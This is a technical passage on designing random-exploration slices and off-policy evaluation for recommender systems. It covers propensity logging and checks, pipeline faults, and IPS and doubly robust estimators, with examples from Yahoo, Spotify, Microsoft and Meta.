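When items have unequal chances of being shown, the data are also less informative after reweighting. *Open Bandit* is a public dataset of fashion recommendations with one log from uniform random choice and another from a policy that adapted to clicks. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) calculates that the uniform log kept its full effective sample size after reweighting, while the adaptive log kept 5.17%, so 100,000 of its rows carry about as much information as 5,170 equally weighted ones.

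An operator worried about narrowing can instead draw a style first and then an item within it. Suppose 9,500 eligible items belong to the dominant style and 500 to a neglected one. Giving every item an equal chance would give the neglected style only 5% of the random impressions, while choosing the style by a coin toss would give it half. Each neglected item would then have a propensity of ε × 1/2 × 1/500 (plus the usual extra if it is the ranker's top choice). The analyst can correct for the unequal chances as long as the system logs them.

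### Where in the pipeline to randomize

Because retrieval, ranking and packing each remove items, a slice can test only the stages after the point of randomization. *ACT* (2025) describes a typical late-stage design. For a small fraction of requests, the system picks two retrieved candidates at random and shows them in prominent positions. The resulting data can show that the ranking model orders retrieved candidates badly, but they contain no evidence about items that were never retrieved.

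Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Taking the Counterfactual Online*, give the general requirement for estimating the difference in clicks between two ranking policies from a log. Any item that either policy would display and that users might click must have had some chance of being shown while the log was collected. If only the top k items reach the screen, users cannot click anything ranked lower, however large the log is.

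Suppose retrieval picks 500 candidates from a million items, and 490 of them belong to one style because retrieval was trained on clicks. A random draw from those candidates will still produce that style 98% of the time. If retrieval is exploiting the proxy, both the deployed policy and the random slice will have the problem, so the difference between their results will mostly fail to show it.

To test retrieval, the system has to draw random items from the eligible catalogue and show them without ranking them. If they were only added to the candidate pool, the ranking model could put them at the bottom. The operator can find which stage to randomize by comparing each style's share of the catalogue, the retrieved candidates, the ranked list and the final screen. If a style falls from 30% of the catalogue to 2% of the retrieved candidates, randomizing only the ranking will miss most of the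 narrowing.

Drawing from the model's top k has a similar weakness. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) presented Bart, a Spotify system that chose shelves of recommendations for the homepage and an explanation for each. According to *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (Yan, 2022), Spotify limited random choice to the 100 items that a separate model scored as most relevant to the user. This spared listeners music they would almost certainly dislike. But if the same flaw in the proxy had put all 100 items there, for example by favoring covers that attract clicks and disappoint listeners, a random choice among them would have disappointed people about as much as the policy's own choice, and the slice would not have revealed the problem.

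A small second draw from the whole eligible set reduces this blind spot. For example, a service with 10,000 eligible items could use 1.5% of decisions for a draw from the top 100 and 0.5% for a draw from all 10,000. Each item in the top 100 except the top choice then has a propensity of 0.015/100 + 0.005/10,000 = 0.0001505, because it can appear through either draw. Each item outside the top 100 has a propensity of 0.0000005, but together these 9,900 items receive almost 0.5% of decisions, which may be enough to compare styles.

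### What each unit can measure

The operator also has to decide whether to randomize a single slot on the screen, one request for a list, a whole session, or a user. This decision determines which outcomes the test can link to the randomization.

| Unit | Outcomes it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Clicks, completed views, reports and refunds for the item shown | Cannot explain what the user does overall |
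| Request | Responses to a whole list, including leaving it | Earlier and later lists also affect the user |
| Session | Session length and purchases during the visit | Effects can carry over into later sessions |
| User | Return visits, cancellations and total spending | Needs many users and more time |

The operator can use random slots to measure outcomes that arrive late. If someone buys an item from a random slot and returns it three weeks later, the order number links the refund to that impression. The operator can then compare refunds per random impression between the dominant style and a neglected one.

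A return visit next month can't be linked to a single slot. If someone saw 1,000 slots this month and 2% were random, about 20 random items and 980 chosen by the ranker could all have influenced whether that person came back. Comparing people who saw many random items with people who saw few doesn't solve this, because heavy users see more of everything and are more likely to return anyway.

Randomizing users solves this problem because one group gets a different policy throughout. Users should be assigned by account where possible. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a later version of Yahoo's random bucket that assigned visitors by browser cookie, so a visitor whose cookie changed could move to another group. Such moves make the groups' long-term outcomes look more alike than they should.

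A good design assigns some users to the deployed policy and others to a plausible alternative, such as the same policy with a cap on the dominant style, and fills 1% of slots in both groups with random items. The operator can then compare retention between the groups and refunds between items. This works better than giving some users a purely random feed, which few people would tolerate for months. If they left, the operator would learn little about narrowing.

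Yan contrasts heavy exploration on a few users with light exploration on everyone. Yahoo's random bucket is an example of the first approach. The Norwegian media company Schibsted took the second, adding 5% random items to the lists its system reranked. Light exploration spreads the burden of random items across all users, but it leaves the operator no unexposed group for comparing retention.

Even slot-level data need a record of the surrounding list. KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, contains videos that the app inserted at random into ordinary recommendation lists. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyzed 893,793 rows of these insertions from 26,998 users. The data omit each video's position and the item it replaced, so the analysis could not account for position. An operator whose logs had the same gaps could not tell how much of a response was due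 to the video and how much to its place in the list.

Whatever the unit, many rows will come from the same people. Treating a thousand impressions from one heavy user as a thousand independent observations makes the margins of error too small, so the analyst should group the rows by user when calculating them.

### Drawing and logging

Engineers should be able to reproduce each random choice. The Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built at Microsoft, sets the random number generator's starting value, or seed, before each draw, using the event's identifier and the application's name. Engineers can later reuse the seed to confirm that it produces the same choice. Including the application's name keeps draws in different experiments from being correlated. If two experiments used only the user's identifier as a seed, the people who saw random headlines might also be the people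 who saw random prices.

The minimum useful record contains the context, the chosen item, its propensity and the outcome. A test of narrowing also needs:

- the eligible set and the probability of every item in it, or enough information to rebuild both
- the item drawn and the item that actually reached the screen
- the slot's position and the item that the random choice displaced
- the version of the model and the seed

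The system should log all of this when it makes the decision and add the outcome later. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft found that some systems stored only a reference to a database entry describing the user or item. Another process might have updated that entry by the time engineers trained a model, and the log would then no longer show the data the policy had used.

Every row also needs the same waiting period for its outcome. MSN waited ten minutes for a click. If the system accepts outcomes as they arrive, items that get quick responses will look better than they are. The Microsoft team gives clickbait as an example. In a refund test, the operator might wait 30 days after every purchase, even if the refund is immediate.

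If nobody logged the propensities, an analyst can try to estimate them. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) estimates the probability of each choice by regression and replaces very low estimates with a minimum value. This prevents enormous weights but provides no data about items the system never showed. In the simulations of *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), using estimated propensities harmed inverse propensity scoring, which divides each outcome by its propensity, more than any other problem tested. The simulated logging policy was hard to reconstruct, and according to the paper, simpler real policies should cause smaller errors. Even so, logging the propensities when the system makes its choices is much easier than estimating them later.

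### Checking the propensities

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that "logging often goes wrong in practice." In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014), Li, Chen and colleagues describe three checks that they and others developed while randomizing spelling corrections in a Microsoft search engine.

The simplest check is to compare how often an item appeared with the sum of its logged propensities. If an item had a 5% chance in each of 100,000 draws, it should appear about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 69. A count of 4,600 is almost six standard deviations too low, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

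This check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an item's true probability is 20% on phones and 80% on computers, with equal traffic from each, but the two figures are reversed in the log. The expected and observed totals are both 50%. A second check, the harmonic mean test, detects the mistake. For each draw, the analyst records 1/p if the draw selected the item and 1/(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the item's logged probability. When the log is correct, the average should be 2, because p × 1/p + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 2. With the reversed figures, the average is 0.2/0.8 + 0.8/0.2 = 4.25.

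Both checks can miss errors. If the log wrongly gives 50% for both devices, the total is correct and the harmonic average is still 2. Checking phones and computers separately would reveal the error. The third check replays each draw from its seed and compares the result with the logged item. This would also expose many such errors, but the system must have stored the seed and all the probabilities.

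Li and colleagues used these statistical checks to find problems in earlier versions of their data, which they fixed before the final collection. Small propensities deserve the most attention. If the log gives 0.001 for an item whose true probability is 0.002, every response to that item counts twice as much as it should.

### Whether the slice may train the model

Random data are useful for training because they include user-item pairs that the policy would not have chosen. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a production recommender with a permanent stream of such data. The system has a fixed probability of inserting a uniformly chosen item at a uniformly chosen position in each list. One part of its model learns from responses to these items and supplies the final ranking score, while another part learns from ordinary traffic.

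Training on random data can help a system that knows too little about neglected items, but it doesn't fix a bad proxy. *ConAlign* presents the random data as a way to recover users' true preferences, but people click on misleading headlines even when those appear at random, so a model trained on these clicks may become better at finding misleading headlines.

Once the slice's data are used in training, they no longer provide an independent test. Suppose each of the ninety neglected items has a true click rate of 4% and receives 100 random impressions. By luck, the best performer will typically get nine or ten clicks. A model trained on these data will favor that item, and evaluating it on the same data will give a click rate of 9% or 10%, while a fresh sample would give about 4%. Refund and survey data have the same problem if they are used in training, or if their chance variation is related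 to that of the clicks.

The operator therefore needs a separate evaluation slice. Li and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of one of their datasets to training and one-third to evaluation. Splitting by user is safer than splitting by impression, which can put the same person's habits in both parts. Engineers also have to keep the evaluation data out of the model's inputs. Recommenders often use an item's recent click rate to predict the next click, and this leaks test data into the model if the rate includes clicks from the evaluation slice.

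Even a separate slice gives less reliable evaluations if its data are reused many times. A team that tries fifty versions of a policy on the same data and launches the winner has selected partly for luck. Testing the winner on new data, collected from the slice after the choice, avoids this problem.

### How published systems did it

The published set-ups differ in what they randomized, but all of the following recorded clicks or similar early responses:

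| System | What it randomized | Source of the random choices | Response recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo homepage, 2008 | Article shown on each visit by a separate group | 16 articles chosen by editors | Clicks |
| MSN homepage, 2016 | 33% of article choices | Articles chosen by editors | Clicks |
| Spotify's Bart, 2018 | Recommendations, using epsilon-greedy | 100 items selected for relevance | Clicks or listening |
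| Twitter advertising, 2020 | Ads on 1% of traffic | Ads available to the prediction model | Clicks |
| Spotify homepage, 2025 | The mix of content types, 1.5% of the time | A fixed set of possible mixes | Streaming from the page |
| *ConAlign*, 2026 | Single items inserted into lists | Items drawn uniformly | User interactions |

Yahoo used its random bucket to decide what everyone else would see. Once an article's estimated click rate in the bucket exceeded that of the current leader, the system promoted it to the main traffic. Some promoted articles would have had high estimates by chance, but the system then tracked their click rates with data from the main traffic. The bucket had run for about eight months when Agarwal and colleagues at Yahoo described it. It was also valuable for evaluating new policies, because when they compared policies using data from the editors' choices, the results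 did not correlate well with live tests.

Twitter kept its random traffic separate from training. Guo and colleagues ran two advertising models for two weeks, each learning only from its own 2% of traffic, and tested both on about 160,000 records from a random policy that served another 1%. The new model predicted clicks slightly better. This was a fair test of click prediction across the available ads, but it could not show whether users or advertisers valued those clicks. Linking the same random impressions to later purchases might have shown that.

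A patent document for Bart, *Personalizing Explainable Recommendations with Bandits* (2023), gives click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples of "satisfaction". If satisfaction is defined this way, a slice of random traffic can reveal items the policy has underrated on the proxy, but it cannot test the proxy itself.

Spotify's more recent design is closer to a test of narrowing, because it randomizes the balance between music and podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws a target mix at random 1.5% of the time and builds the homepage around it. When every mix had the same chance, many pages were far from the user's tastes. Drawing mixes close to the user's past listening produced more positive responses and a better model.

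The new system, which Spotify deployed in March 2025, raised the rate at which podcast impressions led to listening by 36.6% in an A/B test, and total minutes streamed by 1.28%. The old balance had evidently given podcasts too little room, even judged by short-term engagement. But draws close to past listening provide little evidence about people who have listened to almost nothing but music, perhaps because the service seldom offered them anything else. Feijer and colleagues also say their reward focuses on short-term engagement and they plan to add longer-term satisfaction.

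The search-engine study by Li and colleagues has a different gap in its data, which contain no case without the top-ranked spelling correction. To protect users, the system always included that correction and randomized only the others, with probabilities between 10% and 90%. In a narrowed ranking system, a similar rule would always include the items under suspicion, so the random traffic must sometimes replace the policy's favored items with alternatives.

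An operator could adapt most of these designs by tracking an outcome outside the training reward for each random choice. The marketplace that kept 10% of its notifications random did this by measuring conversions after 25 days.

### Faults between the draw and the screen

In a large system, other software often changes the result after the draw. If the log records the changed result with the original probability, later estimates will be wrong.

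| Fault | What happens | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged filter | Software removes the drawn item and shows another | Some items fall short of their expected counts, perhaps only in one country or age group, and the replacements exceed theirs |
| Caching | A server stores one result and serves it many times | The same item appears in long runs, and counts vary more than chance allows |
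| Deduplication | Software removes the random item because it is already elsewhere in the list | The shortfall is largest for items the policy already shows most |
| Business rule | An editor or sales contract fixes what appears in a slot | One item fills the slot for hours, and replaying the seed gives a different item |

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues found that editors at MSN sometimes overrode the algorithm by locking a breaking story in place. A typical system would log the editors' story with the probability of the item the algorithm had chosen. The Decision Service avoids this mismatch by logging the algorithm's choice as soon as it is made, but the analyst still needs to know that users saw something else.

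Caching can be hard to notice because every item can still receive its expected share of impressions over a long period. But if the system serves each draw 50 times, 50,000 impressions contain only 1,000 independent draws, and the standard deviation of an item's count is about seven times what the analyst would expect. The analyst can detect this by counting distinct seeds as well as impressions.

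Deduplication particularly distorts a test of narrowing. Suppose a popular item already appears elsewhere in 60% of lists. The system will discard it from the random slot in those lists, so the item gets only 40% of its expected random impressions. Those impressions come from users the policy did not choose the item for, and these users may like it less than average. The system can avoid this bias by filling the random slot first and building the rest of the list around it.

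A shortcut in the draw can make the logged probabilities wrong. Hong and Boz wanted to choose items in proportion to their estimated click rates, but this was too slow for a catalogue that could contain millions of items. They instead multiplied each estimate by a random number between 0 and 1 and picked the highest results. If two items have estimates of 4% and 2%, a proportional draw picks the first 67% of the time, while the shortcut picks it 75% of the time. Hong and Boz normalized the randomized scores to obtain a probability, but this does not give the shortcut's true selection probability. The analyst would have to calculate that probability or estimate it by repeating the draw many times.

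The right repair depends on whether the fault is related to the item drawn. If editors locked a slot for an hour regardless of the draw, the analyst can remove that whole hour for that slot. Removing only the rows where the drawn item did not appear would keep the rows where the draw happened to match the editors' choice.

If a filter rejects items after they are drawn and the system draws again, the analyst has to recalculate the propensities. For example, if 20 of 100 eligible items fail the filter, each remaining item has a 1/80 chance in a uniform draw. If the log records 1/100 instead, every response will be weighted 25% too heavily. The analyst cannot calculate the correct chance without a record of which items failed, so the filter should run before the draw.

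## Estimating untried policies from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how an untried policy would perform by reweighting logged data, such as logs from random exploration traffic. If the new policy would show an item ten times as often as the old one did, each logged response to that item counts ten times.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose a log has n rows. Each row contains a context x, the item a that the system showed, and an outcome r, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The logging policy showed the item with probability π₀(a|x), which is its propensity. The candidate policy would have shown it with probability π(a|x). Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives the row a weight w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) and estimates the candidate's average outcome as

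(1/n) Σ w r

To see why this works, take a single context and let q(x,a) be the true average outcome when the system shows item a. The item appears with probability π₀(a|x), and each appearance contributes its weight times q(x,a) on average. Adding up all the items gives

Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × q(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a)

The propensities cancel, so the right-hand side equals the candidate's true average outcome. IPS is therefore unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average to the correct value over many repeated logs, even if the logging policy strongly favored a few items.

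The cancellation requires correct propensities and complete support, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of showing every item the candidate might show. An item with a propensity of zero never appears in the log, so IPS counts its outcomes as zero. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, show that the estimate is then too low by exactly what the candidate would have earned from the missing items. The invented service is an extreme case because it had stopped showing 90 of its 100 items by July. If all 100 items sold equally well, the IPS estimate for a policy that showed them evenly would be only 10% of its true sales.

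The derivation works for any outcome, including ones the policy was not trained on. The weights depend only on how the two policies choose items, so an operator can calculate them once and apply them to clicks, refunds and survey answers. Off-policy evaluation can therefore test the proxy, and the only extra requirement is waiting for the slower outcomes to arrive.

### A ten-item example

Suppose a shop has ten items and uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so its top item has a propensity of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The candidate would show all ten equally often. The shop has logged 100,000 impressions and counts a purchase as "kept" if the customer doesn't return it within 30 days:

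| | Top item | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Probability under the candidate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 0.11 | 10 |
| Impressions | 91,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks per impression | 8% | 5% |
| Kept purchases per impression | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The top item received 7,280 clicks and the other nine together received 450. IPS estimates the candidate's click rate as (7,280 × 0.11 + 450 × 10) / 100,000 = 5.3%, compared with 7.7% under the deployed policy. For kept purchases, the counts are 910 and 135, and the same weights give an estimate of 1.45%, compared with 1.05% under the deployed policy. The deployed policy is ahead by 2.4 percentage points on clicks but behind by 0.4 points on kept purchases, which is the pattern that proxy exploitation would produce. The 95% margin of error on the difference in kept purchases is about 0.2 points, so chance is an unlikely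 explanation for it.

That margin is much larger than 100,000 impressions would normally give, because most of the estimate comes from 9,000 rows with large weights. Analysts measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is about 11% of the log, so the 100,000 rows give about as much precision as roughly 11,100 impressions served by the candidate.

If the shop had set ε to 0.01, the other nine items would each have had a propensity of 0.001 and a weight of 100. The effective sample would be 1.1% of the log. The shop would expect 13 or 14 kept purchases from those nine items, and the margin of error would grow to about 0.7 points, too wide to tell which policy was better.

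In both cases, the effective sample is close to a fraction ε of the log, where ε is the share of decisions made at random. The many extra rows for the top item hardly help because the candidate policy would rarely show that item. A log therefore contains less information about alternatives when the logging policy is narrower.

Small changes are much easier to evaluate. With ε = 0.1, a candidate that showed the top item 82% of the time and each of the others 2% would have an effective sample size of 91% of the logged sample. An operator who wants to reverse severe narrowing could therefore do so in steps, using the log from each step to evaluate the next.

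The effective sample size can be misleading when support is missing. With no random traffic, every row would contain the top item and have the same weight of 0.1, so the formula would give 100% even though the log would contain nothing about the other nine items. The analyst can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be 0.1 here.

### Reducing the noise

Large weights can make IPS estimates erratic. Suppose the shop had logged only 1,000 impressions and the nine neglected items happened to appear 108 times instead of the expected 90. The weights would then add up to 1,178. If every item had a purchase rate of 5%, the IPS estimate would be 5.9%.

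Self-normalized IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows, which gives 5% in this case. It relies on the same propensities and support as ordinary IPS and adds a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

How much self-normalizing helps depends on the outcome being measured. If 80% of users were satisfied whatever the shop showed them, self-normalizing would cut the variance of the estimate by 78% in the ten-item example. For kept purchases it would cut the variance by only about 1%, because most of the noise comes from which few impressions happen to lead to a purchase. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports simulations in which self-normalizing helped when weights became very large, but made little difference or slightly increased the error in other cases.

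Self-normalizing can also hide missing support. If the shop had no random traffic, the constant weight of 0.1 would cancel out, and the estimate for a policy that shows all ten items would be the top item's average.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that there is usually a better correction for large logs. Their estimator subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting it, then adds β back:

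β + (1/n) Σ w (r − β)

In large samples, self-normalizing is equivalent to setting β to the candidate's average outcome. This generally differs from the value that minimizes the variance, Cov(w, wr) / Var(w). The difference matters little when the two policies are similar, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalizing a convenient default for very small logs.

Instead of weighting logged outcomes, the *direct method* trains a model on the log to predict the outcome of any item in any context, then averages its predictions for the items the candidate policy would show. This requires no propensities and produces estimates that vary little. But the model has to predict accurately for the items being tested, which a narrowed system's log rarely contains.

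*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the model's predictions, r̂, and uses weighted outcomes to correct them:

(1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a|x) r̂(x,a) + w (r − r̂(x, item shown)) ]

Suppose the model predicts a kept-purchase rate of 1% for all ten items in the shop, but the nine neglected ones reach 1.5%. The first part of the formula gives 1%. The second adds 0.45 percentage points on average, giving the correct rate of 1.45%.

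The estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are correct. If both are slightly wrong, the final error is roughly the product of the two errors. Propensities that are 10% too high and predictions that are 0.5 points too low give an error of only about 0.05 points. But if support is missing, the estimate depends on the model's predictions for the absent items, because there are no outcomes to correct them. The method also removes little noise when the outcome is mostly unpredictable, as rare purchases often are.

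A model can look more accurate than it is on the rows used to train it, which would bias the correction. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021), in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, avoid this with *cross-fitting*: they split the log into parts, correct each part using a model trained on the others, and average the results. They tested the method at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company that had randomly assigned algorithms to choose the design of its ads. They used one algorithm's log to predict another's click rate, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. The method's errors were smaller than those of IPS and an ordinary doubly robust estimator, even when the propensities had to be estimated. The test covered only clicks, so it provides no evidence about slower or rarer outcomes.

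### The interval trap

An estimate is useful only if the analyst knows how uncertain it is. Lee and colleagues warn of an "interval trap", in which miscalculated confidence intervals make every candidate look significant when none is.

Suppose a marketplace chose among five messages at random and logged 10,000 results. A candidate policy that always picks the same message for a given user will match the logged choice in about 2,000 rows, and the other 8,000 will have zero weight. If 20% of users convert, the 95% margin of error on the policy's estimated conversion rate is about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than most realistic improvements.

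Analysts often calculate such margins with a *bootstrap*. They draw many new samples from the rows of the log, allowing repeats, and recalculate the estimate each time. The range containing the middle 95% of these estimates is a reasonable confidence interval. Lee and colleagues warn against calculating an interval for the average of the estimates instead. Treating 1,000 bootstrap estimates as independent observations would shrink the margin from 1.8 points to 0.06, and running more resamples would shrink it further without adding any information. When the same users appear in many rows, the analyst should resample users, keeping each user's rows together.

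Lee and colleagues don't say how narrow the faulty intervals were in their own deployment, but with correct intervals, none of the rewards they considered produced a policy that beat the deployed one.

A correctly calculated interval can still be misleading if the estimate is biased. On about 10,000 impressions from the fashion site behind the Open Bandit dataset, the direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474% for a policy's click rate, but the true rate was 0.420%. Intervals from IPS and related methods included the true rate but were about twenty times wider. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, increasing the log from 500 rows to 50,000 did not reduce the direct method's error, because more data did not fix the faulty model.

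### Replaying a log to a policy that learns

IPS evaluates a fixed policy, but many deployed policies keep learning. The 2010 paper on Yahoo's random bucket also introduced *replay evaluation*, which can simulate this learning. The candidate policy goes through a uniformly random log in order and chooses an item for each row. If its choice matches the logged item, the row counts toward its score and the candidate learns from the outcome. Otherwise, the analyst discards the row. With ten equally likely items, the analyst keeps about one row in ten.

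Lee and colleagues used replay to compare training rewards. In one simulation, two rewards favored the same best policy, but one was available after every event and the other after only 10% of events. Policies trained on the full log performed equally well with either reward. In the replay, the policy trained on the frequent reward was ahead by 50 percentage points early on because it learned much faster.

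Clicks are an attractive proxy partly because purchases are rare. Training on purchases might give a system a better goal, but the system might take too long to learn how to reach it. An operator could still train on clicks and use purchases to check the resulting policy.

### Ranked lists

Ranking makes the problem of support much harder. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill a list of ten from 100 items. If the analyst treats each complete list as a single choice, the candidate and the log will almost never agree. Most methods for rankings therefore make an assumption about how people respond to a list:

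| Method | What must match the log | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-list IPS | The complete list | None about how people read the list |
| Position-wise IPS | One item in one position | The response to an item doesn't depend on the other items |
| Cascade IPS | An item and everything above it | People read downward, so items further down don't affect the response |

With 100 items and ten positions, position-wise IPS needs evidence about only 1,000 item-position combinations. Cascade IPS needs evidence about 100 possibilities for the first position and 9,900 for the first two, but by the tenth position it has to match the whole list, so its estimates become noisier further down the page.

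People also click more on items near the top, whatever those items are. Position-wise IPS accounts for this by comparing items only in the same position, so it can't use clicks on an item in eighth place to estimate how that item would do in first. The *position-based model* can, because it assumes that the chance of a click equals the chance that the user looks at the position multiplied by the item's appeal. If users always look at first place and look at eighth place a quarter of the time, a click rate of 1% in eighth place implies 4% in first. This makes much more of the log usable, but a wrong estimate of how often people look at each position will bias the result.

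Methods that treat items independently can miss much of the benefit of variety, which is a problem when testing for narrowing. Suppose a cooking video in fifth position gets a 2% click rate after four other cooking videos, but 5% after four videos of other kinds. If the log contains mostly runs of cooking videos, position-wise IPS will estimate a click rate of about 2% for that video even under a more varied policy. Cascade IPS can detect the benefit of variety if the log contains enough varied lists.

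### When the log has no random choices

Many large systems always show whatever has the highest score. Each item in the log then has a propensity of 1, and IPS gives a row a weight of 1 if a new policy would make the same choice and 0 if it wouldn't. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon et al., 2025) points out that IPS can therefore never estimate a higher click rate for the new policy than for the old one. A narrowed policy would beat or tie every alternative in this test, whether or not it was exploiting its proxy.

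Yeom and colleagues developed a way around this for ad auctions at the Korean internet company NAVER. The ad with the highest score always wins, but the strength of its rivals varies between auctions. The researchers divide scores into narrow bands and estimate how often the best rival falls into each band. They then approximate an ad's propensity, under both the old and new scoring rules, as the probability that the best rival is in the same band as the ad, given that it isn't in a lower one.

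The first test of the method was a simulation with six candidate bidding policies. The typical error in the estimated change in click rate was 356 percentage points with ordinary IPS, 20 points after self-normalizing, and 5 points after also capping the largest 1% of weights. The true improvements ranged from 35% to 42%, so ordinary IPS was useless for judging their size. All three methods correctly predicted that every candidate would do better than the logging policy, but this was easy because the improvements were so large.

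The live evidence comes from one two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models. The method correctly predicted the direction of the daily difference on 92.9% of days (13 of 14). A simpler version, which fitted standard statistical curves to the rival scores, was right on 78.6% (11 of 14). The two versions were about equally accurate on the size of the difference. But the 14 days are not independent tests, because they all compare the same two models. If one model was ahead on nearly every day, always predicting that it would win would have worked just as well.

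NAVER now uses the method to screen new models and has blocked one before a live test because of a low score. This avoids running an experiment, but the company won't find out if the score was wrong. The method is also of little use for neglected ads, because it still reweights only responses to ads that won.

Tanaka and colleagues instead use the randomness in people's clicks. Even if a system always shows the same list, some users click the third item and others don't. Their estimator applies to value generated after a click, such as a purchase or viewing time. It weights this value by the item's chance of being clicked under the candidate policy, divided by its chance under the logging policy. In their example, the logging policy always places an item third, and 20% of users click it. The candidate would often place it higher, raising its click rate to 48%, so the value after each click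 on it gets a weight of 2.4.

This works if every item that users might click under the candidate policy already had some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. In practice, the analyst also has to predict click rates in lists the system has never shown. If those predictions get the ratio between the old and new click rates wrong, the estimate will be biased.

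Tanaka and colleagues found that the new method had much less bias than the IPS methods for rankings, but they didn't check its estimates against a live test. In their main simulation, every list showed all six items. In a second test, based on viewing data from Kuaishou, each list showed only six of ten items. The new method was still more accurate than the alternatives, but its bias was no longer negligible. An item that is never shown can't be clicked, so this method could not evaluate the July service's ninety missing items.

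### Advertising systems with many stages

At Meta, caching, audience targeting and business rules change the ranking model's results before an ad is shown, and the company doesn't log the probability that an ad will get through all these stages. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights by comparing the impressions that different policies produce.

The researchers first run each candidate policy on the logged requests to see which ads it would choose. They then train a classifier to guess which policy an impression came from. If the classifier gives an impression a 30% chance of coming from the candidate and a 10% chance of coming from the logging policy, the impression gets a weight of 3. They use these weights to train an outcome model that concentrates on the kinds of impressions the candidates would produce. They can then apply a doubly robust correction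 to the model's predictions.

The method assumes that old requests contain enough information to rerun every candidate, and that the response to an impression doesn't depend on which policy served it. The second assumption is doubtful in a test of narrowing, because someone who has seen many similar ads may respond differently to the next one.

Meta had also served the logging policy and five candidates to separate shares of live traffic, so the researchers could compare their estimates with actual click rates. They repeated the evaluation on 50 random subsamples. Random guessing would have picked the best of the five candidates 20% of the time.

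| Method | Identified the best candidate | Average error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated weights | 24% | 4.1% |
| Weighted outcome model | 40% | 11.6% |
| Weighted outcome model with doubly robust correction | 44% | 2.0% |

The best candidates differed by less than the average error of 2%. The weighted outcome model put its top choice only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues concluded that these candidates needed a live test.

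The method did much better in simulations, where the candidates differed more. Even when the candidates had little overlap with the logging policy, the corrected model found the best one in 90% of trials, compared with 60% for IPS. The researchers also use the classifier to estimate how many of a candidate's impressions would have been very unlikely under the logging policy. More data from that policy won't remove the error from impressions its log doesn't cover, so they recommend a live test for candidates that would produce many such impressions.

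### Using the same weights in a live test

Off-policy methods can also make a live test more precise. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) observes that two versions of a ranking system often show the same item. When they do, the user's response adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference between the policies.

His method combines both groups into a single log and weights each outcome by

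[π(a|x) − π′(a|x)] / π₀(a|x)

π and π′ are the two policies, and π₀ is the overall probability of showing the item in the test. If both policies would certainly show the same item, the weight is zero. Suppose each policy gets half the traffic and they show the same item for 80% of requests. If outcomes are equally variable on all requests, the method cuts the variance to a fifth of its usual level, as would five times as much traffic.

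This method suits comparisons between a deployed policy and a mildly capped version of itself, because the two will usually agree. Jeunen proves that, with the best β, its variance is never higher than that of the ordinary comparison of averages, though his evidence on the practical gains comes from simulations. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) extends the method by adjusting how often the test shows each item. In simulations, its best design matched the accuracy of an evenly split A/B test with only 39% to 51% of the traffic.

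These savings apply to outcomes the operator can link to a single choice, such as a click or a refund. They largely disappear for two-month retention, because almost every user will encounter some difference between the policies in that time.

### Changes over months

Weighting one decision at a time estimates what would happen if the candidate policy made that decision and the logging policy made all the others. This is usually good enough for an outcome such as a refund on a single purchase. It can't show whether someone would still use the service after six months under the candidate policy, during which their tastes and habits might change.

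In principle, the analyst can weight whole sequences of choices by multiplying the weights of successive decisions, as Narita and colleagues' estimator does. But the effective sample shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. In the ten-item shop with ε = 0.1, it would fall from 11% of the log for one decision to 1.2% for two and 0.14% for three. A regular user of a ranking system sees the results of hundreds of decisions a month.

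Creators may also respond to a new policy, as they did in the experiment by Su and colleagues. Videos that creators would make only under a broader policy don't exist in the old log, so reweighting the log can't include them. This probably favors the deployed policy, because the log contains the videos creators made while it was running.

The candidate policy would also change once engineers began retraining it on its own results. A broader policy might improve as it learned about neglected items, or it might narrow again within weeks because it was still optimized for clicks. Replay evaluation can show how a policy would learn from a random log, but the logged responses come from people who have been using the old system. To observe these slower changes, an operator has to keep some users on a different policy for months.

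## Running a long-term holdout

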